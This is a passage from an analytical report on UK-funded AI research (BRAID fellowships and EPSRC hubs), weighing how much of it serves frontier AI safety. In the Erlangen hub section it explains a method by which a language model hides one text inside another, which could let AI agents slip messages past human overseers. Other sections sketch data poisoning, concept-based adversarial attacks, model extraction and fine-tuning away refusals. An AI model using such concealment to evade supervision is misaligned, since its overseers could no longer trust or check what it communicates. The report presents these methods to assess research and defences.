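The other six concerned subjects such as copyright, regional growth and trust in the news. Natalie Leesakul of the University of Nottingham went to DSIT's AI policy directorate to study whether regulation makes businesses and consumers more willing to adopt AI. The advertised tasks for her post also included experiments on dangerous capabilities, in almost the same words as for the AISI post. None of the suggested research questions concerned such experiments, so the wording was probably copied from the AISI post, and her fellowship is counted here as other work.

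### The directors' case against a technical idea of safety

In September 2023 the government was preparing for the Bletchley summit and hiring technical experts for its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI. In *A shrinking path to safety*, an Edinburgh Futures Institute post from before the summit, Vallor and Luger accepted that the government needed technical experts but objected that it was seeking too narrow a range of expertise.

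Vallor and Luger see no reason why technical skill should be enough to make AI safe when it was not enough for other dangerous technologies. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, worked less well on darker skin, and during the pandemic they failed to show that some patients were dangerously ill. A secure laboratory needs people who understand the mistakes that tired staff make. Vallor and Luger add that some of the best tools for making AI safer, such as audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), came from teams that included social scientists and philosophers.

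They also argue that the summit's aims depended on judgements technical training does not prepare anyone to make. The government wanted to prevent "significant harm" and to keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions", so someone has to decide which harms are significant and whose values count. By concentrating on future models, the government had also set aside systems that were already hurting people. Safety also competes with other goods, including justice and civil liberty, so a country could make itself safer in ways its citizens would rightly reject.

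Lazar and Nelson similarly argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI.

### The reply from work on severe risks

People who work on severe risks can reply that choosing the right values doesn't help if nobody knows how to make a model follow them. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a July 2023 post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They wrote that nobody had a solution for controlling a superintelligent AI, and that the main existing method would probably fail as models became more capable than people.

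That method was to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. It works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a dangerously flawed program that is too long for anyone to check, the raters may approve it and the training will reward the flaw. A panel of raters from every community in Britain, following values that a citizens' assembly had chosen, could make the same mistake. Leike and Sutskever hoped to have a technical solution by 2027. That date is close, and the methods for aligning models are still imperfect.

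The car safety example also partly supports the other side. Manufacturers could improve their crash tests because they had records of who was dying in accidents. If a model escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic, there might be no chance to learn from the mistake, so researchers need tests that find the danger in advance. Deciding which harms are significant is also easy at that scale, because almost any moral view would count a pandemic.

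But proposals for preventing severe harm raise political questions too. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed a recommendation that governments set "red lines" for AI systems and shut down any system that crosses one. Engineers can test whether a model has crossed a line, but tests can't determine where the line should be or who should have the power to order a shutdown. Some people who sympathise with the safety movement accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety work has traditionally "excluded the public by design".

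On balance, Vallor and Luger are right that technical expertise is not enough, though few safety researchers would deny it. They go too far when they call safety "a human and social concern, not a technical one", and in the next sentence they count technical approaches as part of the answer. Misalignment in particular needs a technical method, which a broader mix of experts would not supply without technical research.

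The practical disagreement is about priorities. A government that was still building its technical team in 2023 had good reason to hire engineers first. The complaint that present-day harms were neglected arguably became stronger in February 2025, when AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) noted that a narrower idea of safety might leave out ethical concerns such as bias, but BRAID and Responsible AI UK still fund research on those concerns.

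Vallor and Luger's argument would also justify direct work on frontier safety that involves no computer science. For example, a philosopher could study whose values a frontier model should follow, or a lawyer could study how a public body should set red lines. BRAID has mostly not funded this kind of research. The projects described above are mainly about the arts, the media and public services.

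### Sorting the programme

Stilgoe's fellowship is the only project identified here as direct work, but two others are plausibly transferable. Alex Taylor of the University of Edinburgh held a fellowship with Microsoft Research on a feminist approach to red-teaming. If it produced a better way to choose testers or notice the failures they overlook, AI companies could use that method when they test for dangerous capabilities. The other is Christopher Burr's scoping study on assurance for digital twins. A developer could use the same kind of tool to set out the argument that a frontier model is safe and find gaps in the evidence.

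If those two cost the average for a fellowship and a scoping study, they would come to about £360,000. Adding all of Stilgoe's award brings the total to about £455,000, just under 3% of the £15.9 million. Direct work alone accounts for at most 0.6% of the money.

The estimate counts the seven UK–US projects and up to eight later fellowships as other work. Some of them may touch on frontier models, particularly any that deal with regulation. Even if all of them were about frontier safety, which is very unlikely, direct and transferable work together would make up only about 15% of the programme.

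## The three hubs for the mathematics of AI

EPSRC ran a competition for hubs in the mathematical and computational foundations of AI. It wanted new methods and theory about how and why modern AI systems behave as they do, and it refused bids that only applied existing methods to a particular field. The winners were ProbAI at Lancaster, the Erlangen hub at Oxford and INFORMED-AI at Bristol, each with five years of funding from February 2024.

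### Whether safety counted in the competition

EPSRC's examples of suitable problems included measuring uncertainty, building cause and effect into models, and dealing with "vulnerabilities". Under the last, it listed robustness, verifiability and interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its answers). Frontier safety researchers work on all three, but EPSRC offered them only as examples.

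Safety was not a criterion for judging bids. Assessors gave most weight to the quality of the research, the strength of the team and the fit to the call, followed by national importance and then management. The quality criterion included plans for "responsible innovation and trusted research". In British research policy, "trusted research" mainly means protecting work from theft or misuse by hostile states, and has little to do with whether AI systems are trustworthy. The word "safety" appeared only in the background notes, in a list of qualities that EPSRC hoped future digital technologies would have.

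Two of the losing bids on EPSRC's shortlist of eight were more relevant to safety than the winners. Mihaela van der Schaar's team at Cambridge, which proposed the "stable and trustworthy" hub, wanted to find out when a whole class of AI tools is bound to be vulnerable to attack. Proving this would save engineers from looking for a defence that cannot exist. Michael Wooldridge's team at Oxford wanted mathematical guarantees for systems of interacting AIs, including ways to prevent them from colluding. Under the criteria, the assessors had no reason to favour these two bids for their work on safety, though they may have had good reasons to prefer others.

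### What each hub received

EPSRC set a range of £6 million to £8 million for its contribution to each hub, which was to cover 80% of the full cost. The universities published higher figures. Lancaster University's *Lancaster leads on new £9 million mathematics for AI research hub* reports £8.5 million from EPSRC for ProbAI, plus more than £1 million from partners. Durham University (2024), a member of the Erlangen hub, calls it a £10 million project. University of Bristol's *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* reports £21 million for Bristol's two hubs together. The other Bristol hub received £12 million, according to *Funding award (£12m EPSRC AI Hub – AI4CI)* (2024), which leaves about £9 million for INFORMED-AI.

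| Hub | Published figure | EPSRC's share, if that is the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProbAI | £8.5m | £6.8m |
| Erlangen | £10m | £8.0m |
| INFORMED-AI | About £9m | £7.2m |
| **Total** | **£27.5m** | **£22.0m** |

Even the lower total slightly exceeds the £20 million that EPSRC had set aside, perhaps because of rounding. The £20 million is still the best figure for the three hubs together, because it fits the £80 million total for all nine hubs.

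### ProbAI: measuring doubt

Many AI models give answers without reliably indicating how likely they are to be right. *ProbAI* (2024), the hub's project summary, describes a plan to build probability and measures of uncertainty into AI methods. The statistician Paul Fearnhead leads the work.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Erlangen AI Hub's *Mathematical Foundations of AI conference brings leading researchers to Oxford* describes a September 2026 conference where Richard Lane of QinetiQ, a defence technology company, asked whether predictions a model makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

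Suppose a company uses a model to decide whether each of 1,000 emails is a scam.

| Stated confidence | Emails | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% |

The model is almost calibrated when it is 60% sure, but it is too confident at the higher levels. A common way to measure this is to average the gaps, giving more weight to the levels with more emails:

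0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.2 percentage points.

Now suppose staff check every email where the model is less than 90% sure. They would expect about 25 mistakes among the 500 emails they don't check, but there are 75. The company could fix this by relabelling "95%" as "85%", so staff would check those emails too.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. This model is right about 753 of the 1,000 emails. If it gave the same answers but reported 75.3% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but staff could not tell which emails to check.

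ProbAI's researchers want to include uncertainty from the start, rather than correct a finished model by relabelling. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine its output. Researchers taking a Bayesian approach consider many sets of weights and give each a probability, based on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data.

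For example, three versions of a flood model might fit a river's records equally well. For 50 millimetres of rain, which is common in the records, they predict water levels of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1 metres. For 150 millimetres, which has never fallen there, they predict 3.5, 4.6 and 6.2 metres. An engineer who saw only one of these predictions would not know that the records are insufficient to determine the water level. A large network has far too many plausible sets of weights to list, so researchers have to approximate, and much of the hub's mathematics is about doing that quickly and accurately.

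ProbAI Hub's *Winter Newsletter* (2025) describes a project of this kind by Teresa Klatzer at the University of Edinburgh. Biologists use fluorescence microscopes to look at living cells, but too much light damages the cells, so they must use little light and the pictures contain very little information. Klatzer plans to combine a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, with a physical model of the microscope. The diffusion model represents what such pictures usually look like, and the physical model gives the probability that a given picture would have produced the light the camera detected. Together they give a probability for each possible picture, and a computer can then draw samples. If a thin strand appears in 95 of 100 samples, a biologist has good reason to think it is real, but a strand that appears in only 40 may be an artefact of the model.

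Klatzer reports state-of-the-art results from earlier work on ordinary images taken in very low light, but the microscopy project had just started in December 2025. Another of the hub's fellows, Rocco Caprio at Warwick, studies how quickly the algorithms behind such models settle on an answer and how stable they are. The hub has also funded small projects on subjects such as genetic epidemiology and held an event on environmental science. This work is useful but only distantly related to severe risks.

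Most existing methods for measuring uncertainty do not fit language models directly. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library from outside the hub, explains that these methods assume the answer is a number or one of a fixed list of categories. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. One solution, called semantic entropy, is to ask the question several times, group the replies by meaning and measure how widely they are spread across the groups.

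Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a contract ends. Seven replies mean March, two mean May and one means June. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits.

The score would be zero if all ten replies agreed and about 3.3 if they all differed. A high score is a useful warning, but a low score is weaker evidence because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

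### The Erlangen hub: symmetry and shape

The Oxford hub takes its name from a programme that the mathematician Felix Klein published in 1872. Klein proposed that each kind of geometry is the study of what stays the same under certain changes. In school geometry, for instance, sliding or turning a triangle doesn't change its angles or side lengths. Michael Bronstein, the hub's director, and his colleagues want to use similar ideas to explain existing AI methods and design better ones.

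In machine learning, a symmetry is a change to the input that should leave the answer the same or change it in a predictable way. A molecule's energy, for example, does not depend on the order in which a chemist lists its atoms.

Consider one layer of a network that takes in a number for each of 100 atoms and gives out a new number for each. An ordinary layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so it has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. Now require that listing the atoms in a different order only reorders the outputs in the same way. Since any atom could change places with any other, every atom must have the same effect on its own output, and every atom must have the same effect on each of the others. That leaves two weights, *a* and *b*:

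output for an atom = *a* × (its own input) + *b* × (the sum of the other inputs).

The layer needs far less data to learn two weights than 10,000, but it can never learn anything that depends on the order of the list. This restriction suits molecules but not sentences, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ only in word order.

Building the wrong symmetry into a network can make a task impossible. Suppose a network must give the same answer when a picture is turned upside down. In a typeface where a 9 is an upside-down 6, it must give both digits the same label. If it is tested on equal numbers of each, it can get at most half of them right, however much data it was trained on.

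Researchers disagree about how much symmetry to build into a network. Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam argued at the 2026 conference that building it in no longer adds overhead and that making models bigger does not replace it. But Erlangen AI Hub's *Publications* includes a 2025 paper by Ahmed Elhag, Bronstein and colleagues on learning the forces between atoms without built-in symmetry. A network that learns a symmetry from data may follow it closely, but it lacks the guarantee that building it in provides and could break the symmetry on an unfamiliar input.

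The hub also uses topology, which studies features that survive stretching, such as holes. To find holes in data, researchers can draw a disc around each data point and slowly enlarge all the discs. If 12 points are spaced like the hours on a clock face with a radius of 1, the discs join into a ring at a radius of about 0.26 and fill the hole in the middle at a radius of 1. A hole that lasts this long is probably a real feature of the data, while one that appears at 0.26 and disappears at 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

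A language model represents its inputs as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can look for holes there too. In *Holes in Latent Space*, Aideen Fay, Anthea Monod and colleagues study how adversarial influence changes the shape of such a space. If attacks change it in a recognisable way, a developer could use that change to detect an attack that doesn't show in the model's answers.

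In another paper on the hub's list, Antonio Norelli and Bronstein reported in 2025 that a language model can hide one text inside another of the same length. One method uses the model's ranking of possible next words. Suppose the first three words of a secret message are the model's 3rd, 1st and 12th most likely choices. The sender gives the model a different opening, such as the start of a recipe, and makes it choose the 3rd, 1st and 12th most likely words there instead. The result reads like a slightly odd recipe. Anyone with the same model and opening can work out the ranks and recover the message.

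This matters for frontier safety because people often supervise AI agents by reading what they write, which is not enough if an agent can hide instructions to another agent in an ordinary-looking message.

Two talks at the 2026 conference dealt with how networks learn. In one, Eng-Jon Ong offered an explanation of "grokking", in which a network gets every training example right but does well on new examples only much later. Ong described three phases: the network first memorises the training data; then weight decay, a standard part of training that gradually shrinks the weights, removes the parts that carry no useful information; finally, the weights line up with each other, which leaves a simpler network. In Ong's experiments, the simpler network did better on new examples and on ones that an attacker had altered.

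Coralia Cartis of Oxford spoke about recovering training data from a trained network. The method needs the weights from before and after training and the network's gradients, which show how its errors change as each weight changes. Cartis reported that if the network is wide enough, an algorithm can recover training examples efficiently from only some of the weights. An outsider would rarely have all this information, so the risk to privacy may be limited, but an official auditor might have it and could use such a method to check whether a company had trained a model on dangerous material.

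Erlangen AI Hub's *Over 20 Hub papers accepted at ICLR 2026* reports that Bronstein and his colleagues contributed 17 papers to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Alessandro Abate co-wrote another, on problems in training language models to reason. He also works with Thom Badings on correct-by-construction controllers for drones and vehicles, according to Erlangen AI Hub's *Conference Round-Up*. That research is close to the drone proofs in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems.

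### INFORMED-AI: many agents on an unreliable network

INFORMED-AI, led by Sidharth Jaggi at Bristol, studies systems in which many AI agents communicate with each other. Such a system can fail even if every agent does its job well. The hub's bid gave the example of self-driving cars that all receive the same traffic report, all choose the same clear road and block it. Smart homes could also destabilise the electricity grid if they all switch on their appliances when the wind picks up.

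The hub's main tool is information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to work out how much information anyone can send over an unreliable connection. Suppose two robots exchange ones and zeros by radio, and interference flips one in ten at random. Shannon proved that each symbol can then carry at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

of information. The robots therefore need almost 1,900 symbols to send 1,000 bits reliably, and no future invention will reduce that number unless it also reduces the interference. Jaggi's team wants to find similar limits on how well groups of agents can learn and make decisions together.

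An agent that an attacker controls is harder to deal with than random interference. Suppose three sensors vote on whether a pipe has burst, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 97% of the time. If an attacker takes over one sensor and always makes it vote the wrong way, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which is 81% of the time. That is worse than the 90% from a single sensor the attacker doesn't control. With five sensors, one under the attacker's control, the majority is right about 95% of the time.

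The INFORMED-AI Hub's *Research* describes work on how agents can watch their neighbours and isolate a threat without a central controller. The researchers also study which agents should be connected to each other. Connecting them all is not always best, and one possible reason is that false reports then spread faster too. A third subject is teams whose members have different goals or abilities.

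Jonathan Lawry, a member of the hub, wrote a 2024 paper on detecting "zealots", agents that never change their minds. For example, ten honest agents might think there is an 80% chance of a fire, while one zealot always reports 10%. If the honest agents adopt the average of all 11 reports each round, their estimate falls to 74% after one round and about 20% after 20 rounds, without any new evidence.

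Lawry's title refers to "bounded confidence", a rule under which agents listen only to others whose views are fairly close to their own. If the honest agents ignore anyone more than 30 percentage points away, the zealot has no effect. But a more careful attacker could report 60%, which is close enough to count, and gradually pull everyone down to that figure. The rule would also lead agents to ignore an honest agent that was the first to notice something important.

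In November 2025, the INFORMED-AI Hub's *Publications* page listed only three papers from the hub's own period. It included papers on scheduling in a quantum switch and on codes that work when an adversary interferes with the channel, but none on language models. The list may be incomplete, since university publication lists are often out of date.

### Does better theory make AI safer?

Research on measuring a model's uncertainty, such as conformal prediction, is arguably relevant to frontier safety because people can supervise a model more easily if it flags its doubtful answers. An AI agent with a reliable measure of its own uncertainty could stop and ask for permission before taking an action it is unsure about.

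Theory could also make safety tests more informative. A test covers only a small sample of the situations a model will meet, so evaluators have to assume that the model will behave similarly in the rest. Grokking shows why this is risky. A network that has memorised its training data and one that has learned the underlying rule can score identically on that data but behave very differently on new examples. If researchers could tell the two apart by looking at the weights, they would depend less on thinking of a test that exposes the difference.

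George Williamson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, argued at the Erlangen conference that understanding when AI systems stay predictable and when they fail becomes a practical matter as AI moves into defence, power and public services.

The main objection is that the same theory makes models more capable. Fearnhead promised that ProbAI would enable "new, more powerful AI tools" as well as more reliable ones. The University of Oxford's *Erlangen AI Hub* describes the hub's purpose as using mathematics to "unlock new, more intelligent systems". These promises are plausible, even though researchers naturally make such promises to funders. A network with the right symmetry learns more from the same data, and a cheaper training method lets a company train a larger model for the same cost.

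Research on scaling laws, the subject of a workshop that ProbAI planned for June 2026, can serve both safety and the development of stronger models. Suppose a model's errors in predicting text fall by 11% each time developers use ten times as much computing power. A government could use that rule to prepare for stronger models, while a company could use it to decide which stronger model to build. The rule is more useful to the company, because a general fall in errors does not show which dangerous abilities will appear.

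Even calibration has a harmful use, because a trustworthy confidence score would help an attacker recognise the right answer among many attempts.

The guarantees also may not apply to frontier models. Mathematicians often have to assume that a network is very wide, that new data resemble the old, or that agents follow simple rules. Promising measures sometimes turn out to be unreliable too. Charlie Tan, Bronstein and colleagues described the limitations of fractal dimension, a measure of geometric complexity that researchers had hoped would predict how well a network handles new data. The Erlangen hub's publications page lists no papers under "understanding learning", the theme closest to that question, although many papers on the page are not sorted by theme.

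The symmetry guarantees hold for models of any size, but they have the same limit as the drone proofs, because nobody knows of a symmetry that separates harmless answers from harmful ones. Measuring uncertainty doesn't reveal a model's aims either, since a model that pursues the wrong goal may have little uncertainty about how to achieve it.

The worry about capabilities is weaker for these hubs than in general. They share £20 million over five years, a tiny sum next to what AI companies spend, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to seek more efficient methods. Companies have less reason to pay for theory whose main use is to reveal problems with their own models, so public money can make more difference there. This is a reason to fund theory about supervision, attacks and testing, but not all theory is safety research, and EPSRC left the choice of subject to the teams.

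### Sorting the hubs

None of the three hubs counts as direct work, because none has frontier safety as its stated aim. Part of each hub's work counts as transferable.

| Hub | Transferable part | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| ProbAI | General methods for measuring a model's uncertainty | Microscopy, environmental science, epidemiology |
| Erlangen | Attacks on language models, hidden messages, how networks generalise | Pure mathematics, chemistry, biology, network science |
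| INFORMED-AI | Detecting compromised agents | Quantum switches, communication codes, traffic and energy systems |

INFORMED-AI only just qualifies, because its bid was about "relatively simple agents" and language model agents are not simple. A compromised language model could argue, change its story and adapt to whatever rule the others used to detect it, which makes it harder to describe than a zealot that always reports the same number. The project still qualifies because researchers could test a detection rule on a team of language model agents and learn whether it works.

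If all the funding for the three hubs counted as transferable, the total would be £20 million, a quarter of the £80 million for the nine hubs. The true figure is probably much lower. The Erlangen hub lists more than 80 papers, on subjects that include fruit-fly brains, magnetic monopoles and criminal networks, and only a handful of the titles mention language models.

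## The six hubs for science, engineering and real-world data

EPSRC funded most of the other six hubs to apply AI. In its call, UKRI asked for research that would "accelerate AI adoption", and bidders chose between two streams. Bidders in the "real data" stream had to work on a general problem, such as measuring uncertainty or learning from real-time data, and apply the results to a partner's problem before the grant ended. Those in the science stream had to use AI to speed up research in a field such as chemistry or materials.

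| Hub | Lead | Purpose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative models | David Barber, University College London (UCL) | Tools for adapting generative AI | Up to £12m |
| Collective intelligence (AI4CI) | Seth Bullock, Bristol | Advice drawn from data on many people and devices | £12m or £12.8m |
| Causality in healthcare (CHAI) | Sotirios Tsaftaris, Edinburgh | Predicting and preventing disease | £12m |
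| Electronics (APRIL) | Themis Prodromakis, Edinburgh | Faster design of materials and chips | £12m |
| Chemistry (AIchemy) | Andrew Cooper, Liverpool, and Kim Jelfs, Imperial | Discovering molecules with AI and robots | Up to £12m |
| Edge AI | Rajiv Ranjan, Newcastle | Protecting AI on local devices from attacks and bad data | £12m |

"Up to £12m" is the call's limit on each hub's full cost. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation* describes its two awards as £12 million each from EPSRC, but this figure is probably the full cost too. The University of Hull, a member of the edge AI hub, lists the hub's grant at £9,614,247, almost exactly 80% of £12 million. Six grants of that size would total about £58 million, close to the £60 million EPSRC had set aside.

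### What "responsible" required

Every hub had to build "responsible innovation" into its work, which meant thinking about the ethical and social effects of the research while doing it. Bidders were to consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate". Their plans for this were one of four parts of the quality criterion, and EPSRC reserved the right to refuse a project that overlooked ethical concerns.

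The call was much more specific about other duties than about responsible innovation. Each hub had to pay for a member of staff responsible for equality and diversity, and EPSRC expected a full-time manager for business engagement. Responsible innovation had no dedicated post or measure of success. A chemistry hub could meet the requirement by discussing the uses of its discoveries with an ethicist and keeping its data secure. The requirement affected how the hubs worked but did not direct them towards safety research.

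### Generative models: the hub closest to the frontier laboratories

The UCL hub works on models that produce text, images, video or computer code, like those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Gen AI Hub's *FAQs*, its main goal is to give British companies, scientists and government tools to fine-tune these models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little more on specialised data, such as a law firm's contracts. The hub also aims to help start-ups, contribute to open-source software and protect privacy. Its objectives closest to safety are to build constraints into models, understand how well language models reason, and clarify who is legally responsible when a model's output is faulty.

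Anyone who can fine-tune a model to draft better contracts can also fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This risk is well known, and when the tools and models are open source, no company can intervene. The hub's list of objectives doesn't mention the risk, but the hub's tools may add little to it, since fine-tuning tools were already easy to get.

One of the hub's main technical results is a way to train image generators with less computation. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up over many steps. To save time, researchers can train a second model, called a student, to produce the picture in one step. They usually need two large networks to guide the student, one representing real pictures and one representing the student's. *DiffRatio* (2025), whose authors include Mingtian Zhang, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and David Barber,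 replaces both with a single smaller network that estimates how much more common a picture is among real pictures than among the student's.

Suppose pictures differed only in brightness, *x*. Real pictures follow a normal distribution with an average of 5, the student's follow one with an average of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions is then

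log(real / student) = 2*x* − 8.

This rises by 2 for every unit of brightness, so the student should make its pictures brighter. The older method finds the same slope by estimating one curve for each distribution and subtracting: (5 − *x*) − (3 − *x*) = 2. An error in either curve ends up in the answer, and estimating the ratio directly avoids that.

The Gen AI Hub reported that the method cut the graphics-card memory needed for training by up to 50%. It scored 1.41 on a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better, and beat most methods that rely on a teacher model. This is good efficiency research, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous, and cheap realistic pictures are useful to fraudsters as well as designers.

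The hub's clearest contribution to security is a new kind of adversarial attack. Older attacks such as PGD make tiny changes to one photograph. Andi Zhang, Samuel Kaski and two colleagues instead start with a concept, such as a particular dog. They use an image generator to create new pictures of it in other poses and places, and steer the generator towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong.

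This would work better because the attacker can try many photographs. Suppose a classifier mislabels one in every 200 ordinary photographs of the dog. An attacker with a single photograph has to hope that a tiny change will fool the classifier, but one who generates 2,000 new photographs should find about ten mistakes without changing any pixels. An attacker who steers the generator will find them faster. A defence that looks for hidden noise will not help, because these photographs contain none.

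The Gen AI Hub's *Hub researchers use concept-based attack to stress test AI safety* reports "significantly higher success rates" than older attacks but gives no figure. It also describes the method as tricking generative models, although the method actually uses a generative model to make pictures that trick another model into misclassifying them. The method could still be useful for frontier safety, because testers could use natural-looking pictures to see whether a frontier model's safeguards fail.

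The hub also pays for evaluation. In 2026 it gave four teams, chosen from almost 100 applications, a total of £400,000 to build datasets. Two of the datasets are benchmarks. One, led by Northumbria University, will test language models on preventing satellite collisions, including whether they accurately report their uncertainty. Wai Lok Woo, who works on it, said operators already make more than 144,000 emergency manoeuvres a year. The other, led by the University of Sheffield with the fact-checking charity Full Fact, will test how well models check claims against long documents that mix text and images. The remaining two teams are recording sounds in places such as kitchens, and the movements of professional dancers.

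The Gen AI Hub's *Universities awarded £400,000 to build datasets shaping the future of AI* promises systems "better aligned with the real world". This seems to mean models trained and tested on realistic data, which has little to do with misalignment. The satellite benchmark is about a serious hazard, but it counts as other work for the same reason as a fixed list of clinical questions.

Most of the hub's remaining output is further from safety. Niven (2025), in *Gen AI Hub at NeurIPS*, reports that Arthur Gretton of UCL had five papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their titles cover estimating cause and effect and the limits of statistical tests. The hub's list of papers for 2026 includes work on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, labelling cells, and a benchmark that combines common sense with arithmetic. At a workshop with the ProbAI hub, researchers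 chose three subjects for future collaboration: generative AI for science, generation in one or a few steps, and better diffusion models. Barber invited colleagues at the workshop to help build a "diffusion model killer", according to the Gen AI Hub's *Cross-Hub collaboration takes shape after methodology workshop*.

None of these results is about alignment or interpretability. The benchmarks count as evaluation work, but they don't test for dangerous capabilities. The concept-based attack is relevant to misuse because an attacker could use it to get past a safeguard. Two of the hub's working groups could produce something closer to frontier safety. Jack Stilgoe, who held the BRAID fellowship at AISI, leads one on responsible AI with Miguel Rodrigues. Barber leads the other with Michael Wooldridge, one of the unsuccessful bidders for a mathematics hub. The Gen AI Hub's stated purpose is to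 make models whose outputs people can trust and that help them work more efficiently.

Barber's next project also emphasises access. He will lead SOFAIR, a new laboratory that will develop open-source AI. It is one of two that EPSRC is funding with £60 million. The Gen AI Hub's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* describes the scheme's aim as making AI more open, efficient and useful.

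### Edge AI: attacks and bad data on local devices

Edge AI runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a heart monitor or a car, instead of in a distant data centre. This saves time and means private data need not be sent elsewhere. But the devices are often small, cheap and easy for an attacker to reach. The Newcastle hub studies both deliberate attacks and faulty data, which it calls cyber-disturbances. Its two applications are healthcare and autonomous electric vehicles, and its grant runs until January 2029.

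Slides from the Edge AI Hub list the main threats. Data may be missing, duplicated or noisy, or an attacker may poison it by planting false examples for a model to learn from. An attacker may also try to reconstruct the model. In a talk at the electronics hub, *Artificial Intelligence Theme of Edge AI Hub*, Ojha (2024) explained that the AI team wants to monitor how such disturbances affect the quality of the data and the model.

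An example with invented numbers shows how poisoning could work in an electric car. Every night, the car's software takes 100 recent battery temperatures and sets an alarm at their average plus three standard deviations. Normal readings average 30°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, so the alarm goes off at 36°C.

An attacker gets into the stored log and replaces ten of the readings with 50°C. The average rises only to 32°C, but the standard deviation jumps to 6.3°C, and that night the software moves the alarm to

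32 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 51°C.

An attacker changes only a tenth of the data and doesn't touch the alarm. The next day the battery overheats to 50°C and the driver gets no warning.

A simple defence is to use statistics that a few extreme values cannot move far. The software can use the median, the middle reading, instead of the average. It can measure the spread by the median distance from the median, multiplied by about 1.48 to match the standard deviation on clean data. With the same ten false readings, the median is about 30.3°C and the spread about 2.3°C, so the alarm threshold moves only from 36°C to about 37°C and the software still detects the overheating battery.

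This works as long as most of the readings are genuine, because an attacker who controls more than half of them also controls the median. The defence also has a drawback when conditions really change. In the first few days of a heatwave, the software would treat true readings as outliers and might raise false alarms.

The hub's slides and Ojha's talk describe aims but report no measured effects. The nearest measured evidence comes from UNICAD, the defence from Trustworthy Autonomous Systems that greatly improved accuracy on attacked pictures. Neeraj Suri, who helped build UNICAD, is now a co-investigator on the edge AI hub. But UNICAD deals with pictures altered after training, so its results don't show how well a defence against poisoning would work.

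Model reconstruction is more directly relevant to frontier laboratories. Suppose a device predicts a machine's remaining life from three measurements by multiplying each by a secret weight, adding the results and adding a constant. An attacker who can enter any values can copy the whole model with four queries. Setting all three measurements to zero reveals the constant, and setting each in turn to one and the others to zero reveals its weight. The same principle applies to a neural network, though copying one takes vastly more queries and the copy is only approximate. A good copy of a frontier model could be dangerous if someone ran it without the original's safeguards.

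Lancaster's part of the hub is explicitly about threats like these. Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* describes research led by Peter Garraghan, with Suri, on cyber risks to machine learning and generative AI at the edge. The £500,000 is about 5% of the hub's grant. Other members may also be doing transferable security research, but much of the hub's other work is on edge computing and its use in hospitals and vehicles.

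Poisoning also affects large language models, because developers train them on web pages that anyone can write. Taking the median would not help there, since text has no middle value, but research on detecting changes in training data or a model's behaviour might. STL Partners' *Inside the National Edge AI Hub*, based on an interview with Ranjan in February 2026, describes the hub's central purpose as making edge AI safe, resilient and trustworthy. "Safe" here mostly means that a device keeps working properly when something goes wrong around it.

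### Healthcare, and why causes matter

Of the other four hubs, only CHAI, the Edinburgh healthcare hub, has safety among its stated aims. It aims to make AI safer to use in medicine and to improve the early prediction, diagnosis and prevention of diseases including Alzheimer's, cancer and diabetes. Its main method is causal modelling, which estimates what would happen if a doctor did something different, whereas an ordinary correlational model only identifies which things tend to occur together.

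Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with an infection. Half were severely ill, and doctors gave a drug mostly to them.

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| All | 500 | 82 (16.4%) | 500 | 46 (9.2%) |

A model that looked only at the bottom row would link the drug with a higher death rate, and might advise doctors to stop using it. But in both groups, patients who got the drug did better. A causal model takes account of the fact that severe illness led doctors to prescribe the drug and also made death more likely. It averages the two groups according to their share of all patients:

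- with the drug for everyone, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%
- with the drug for nobody, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%

If the hospital followed the correlational model, deaths among 1,000 similar patients would rise from 128 to 170. If it gave everyone the drug, they would fall to 110.

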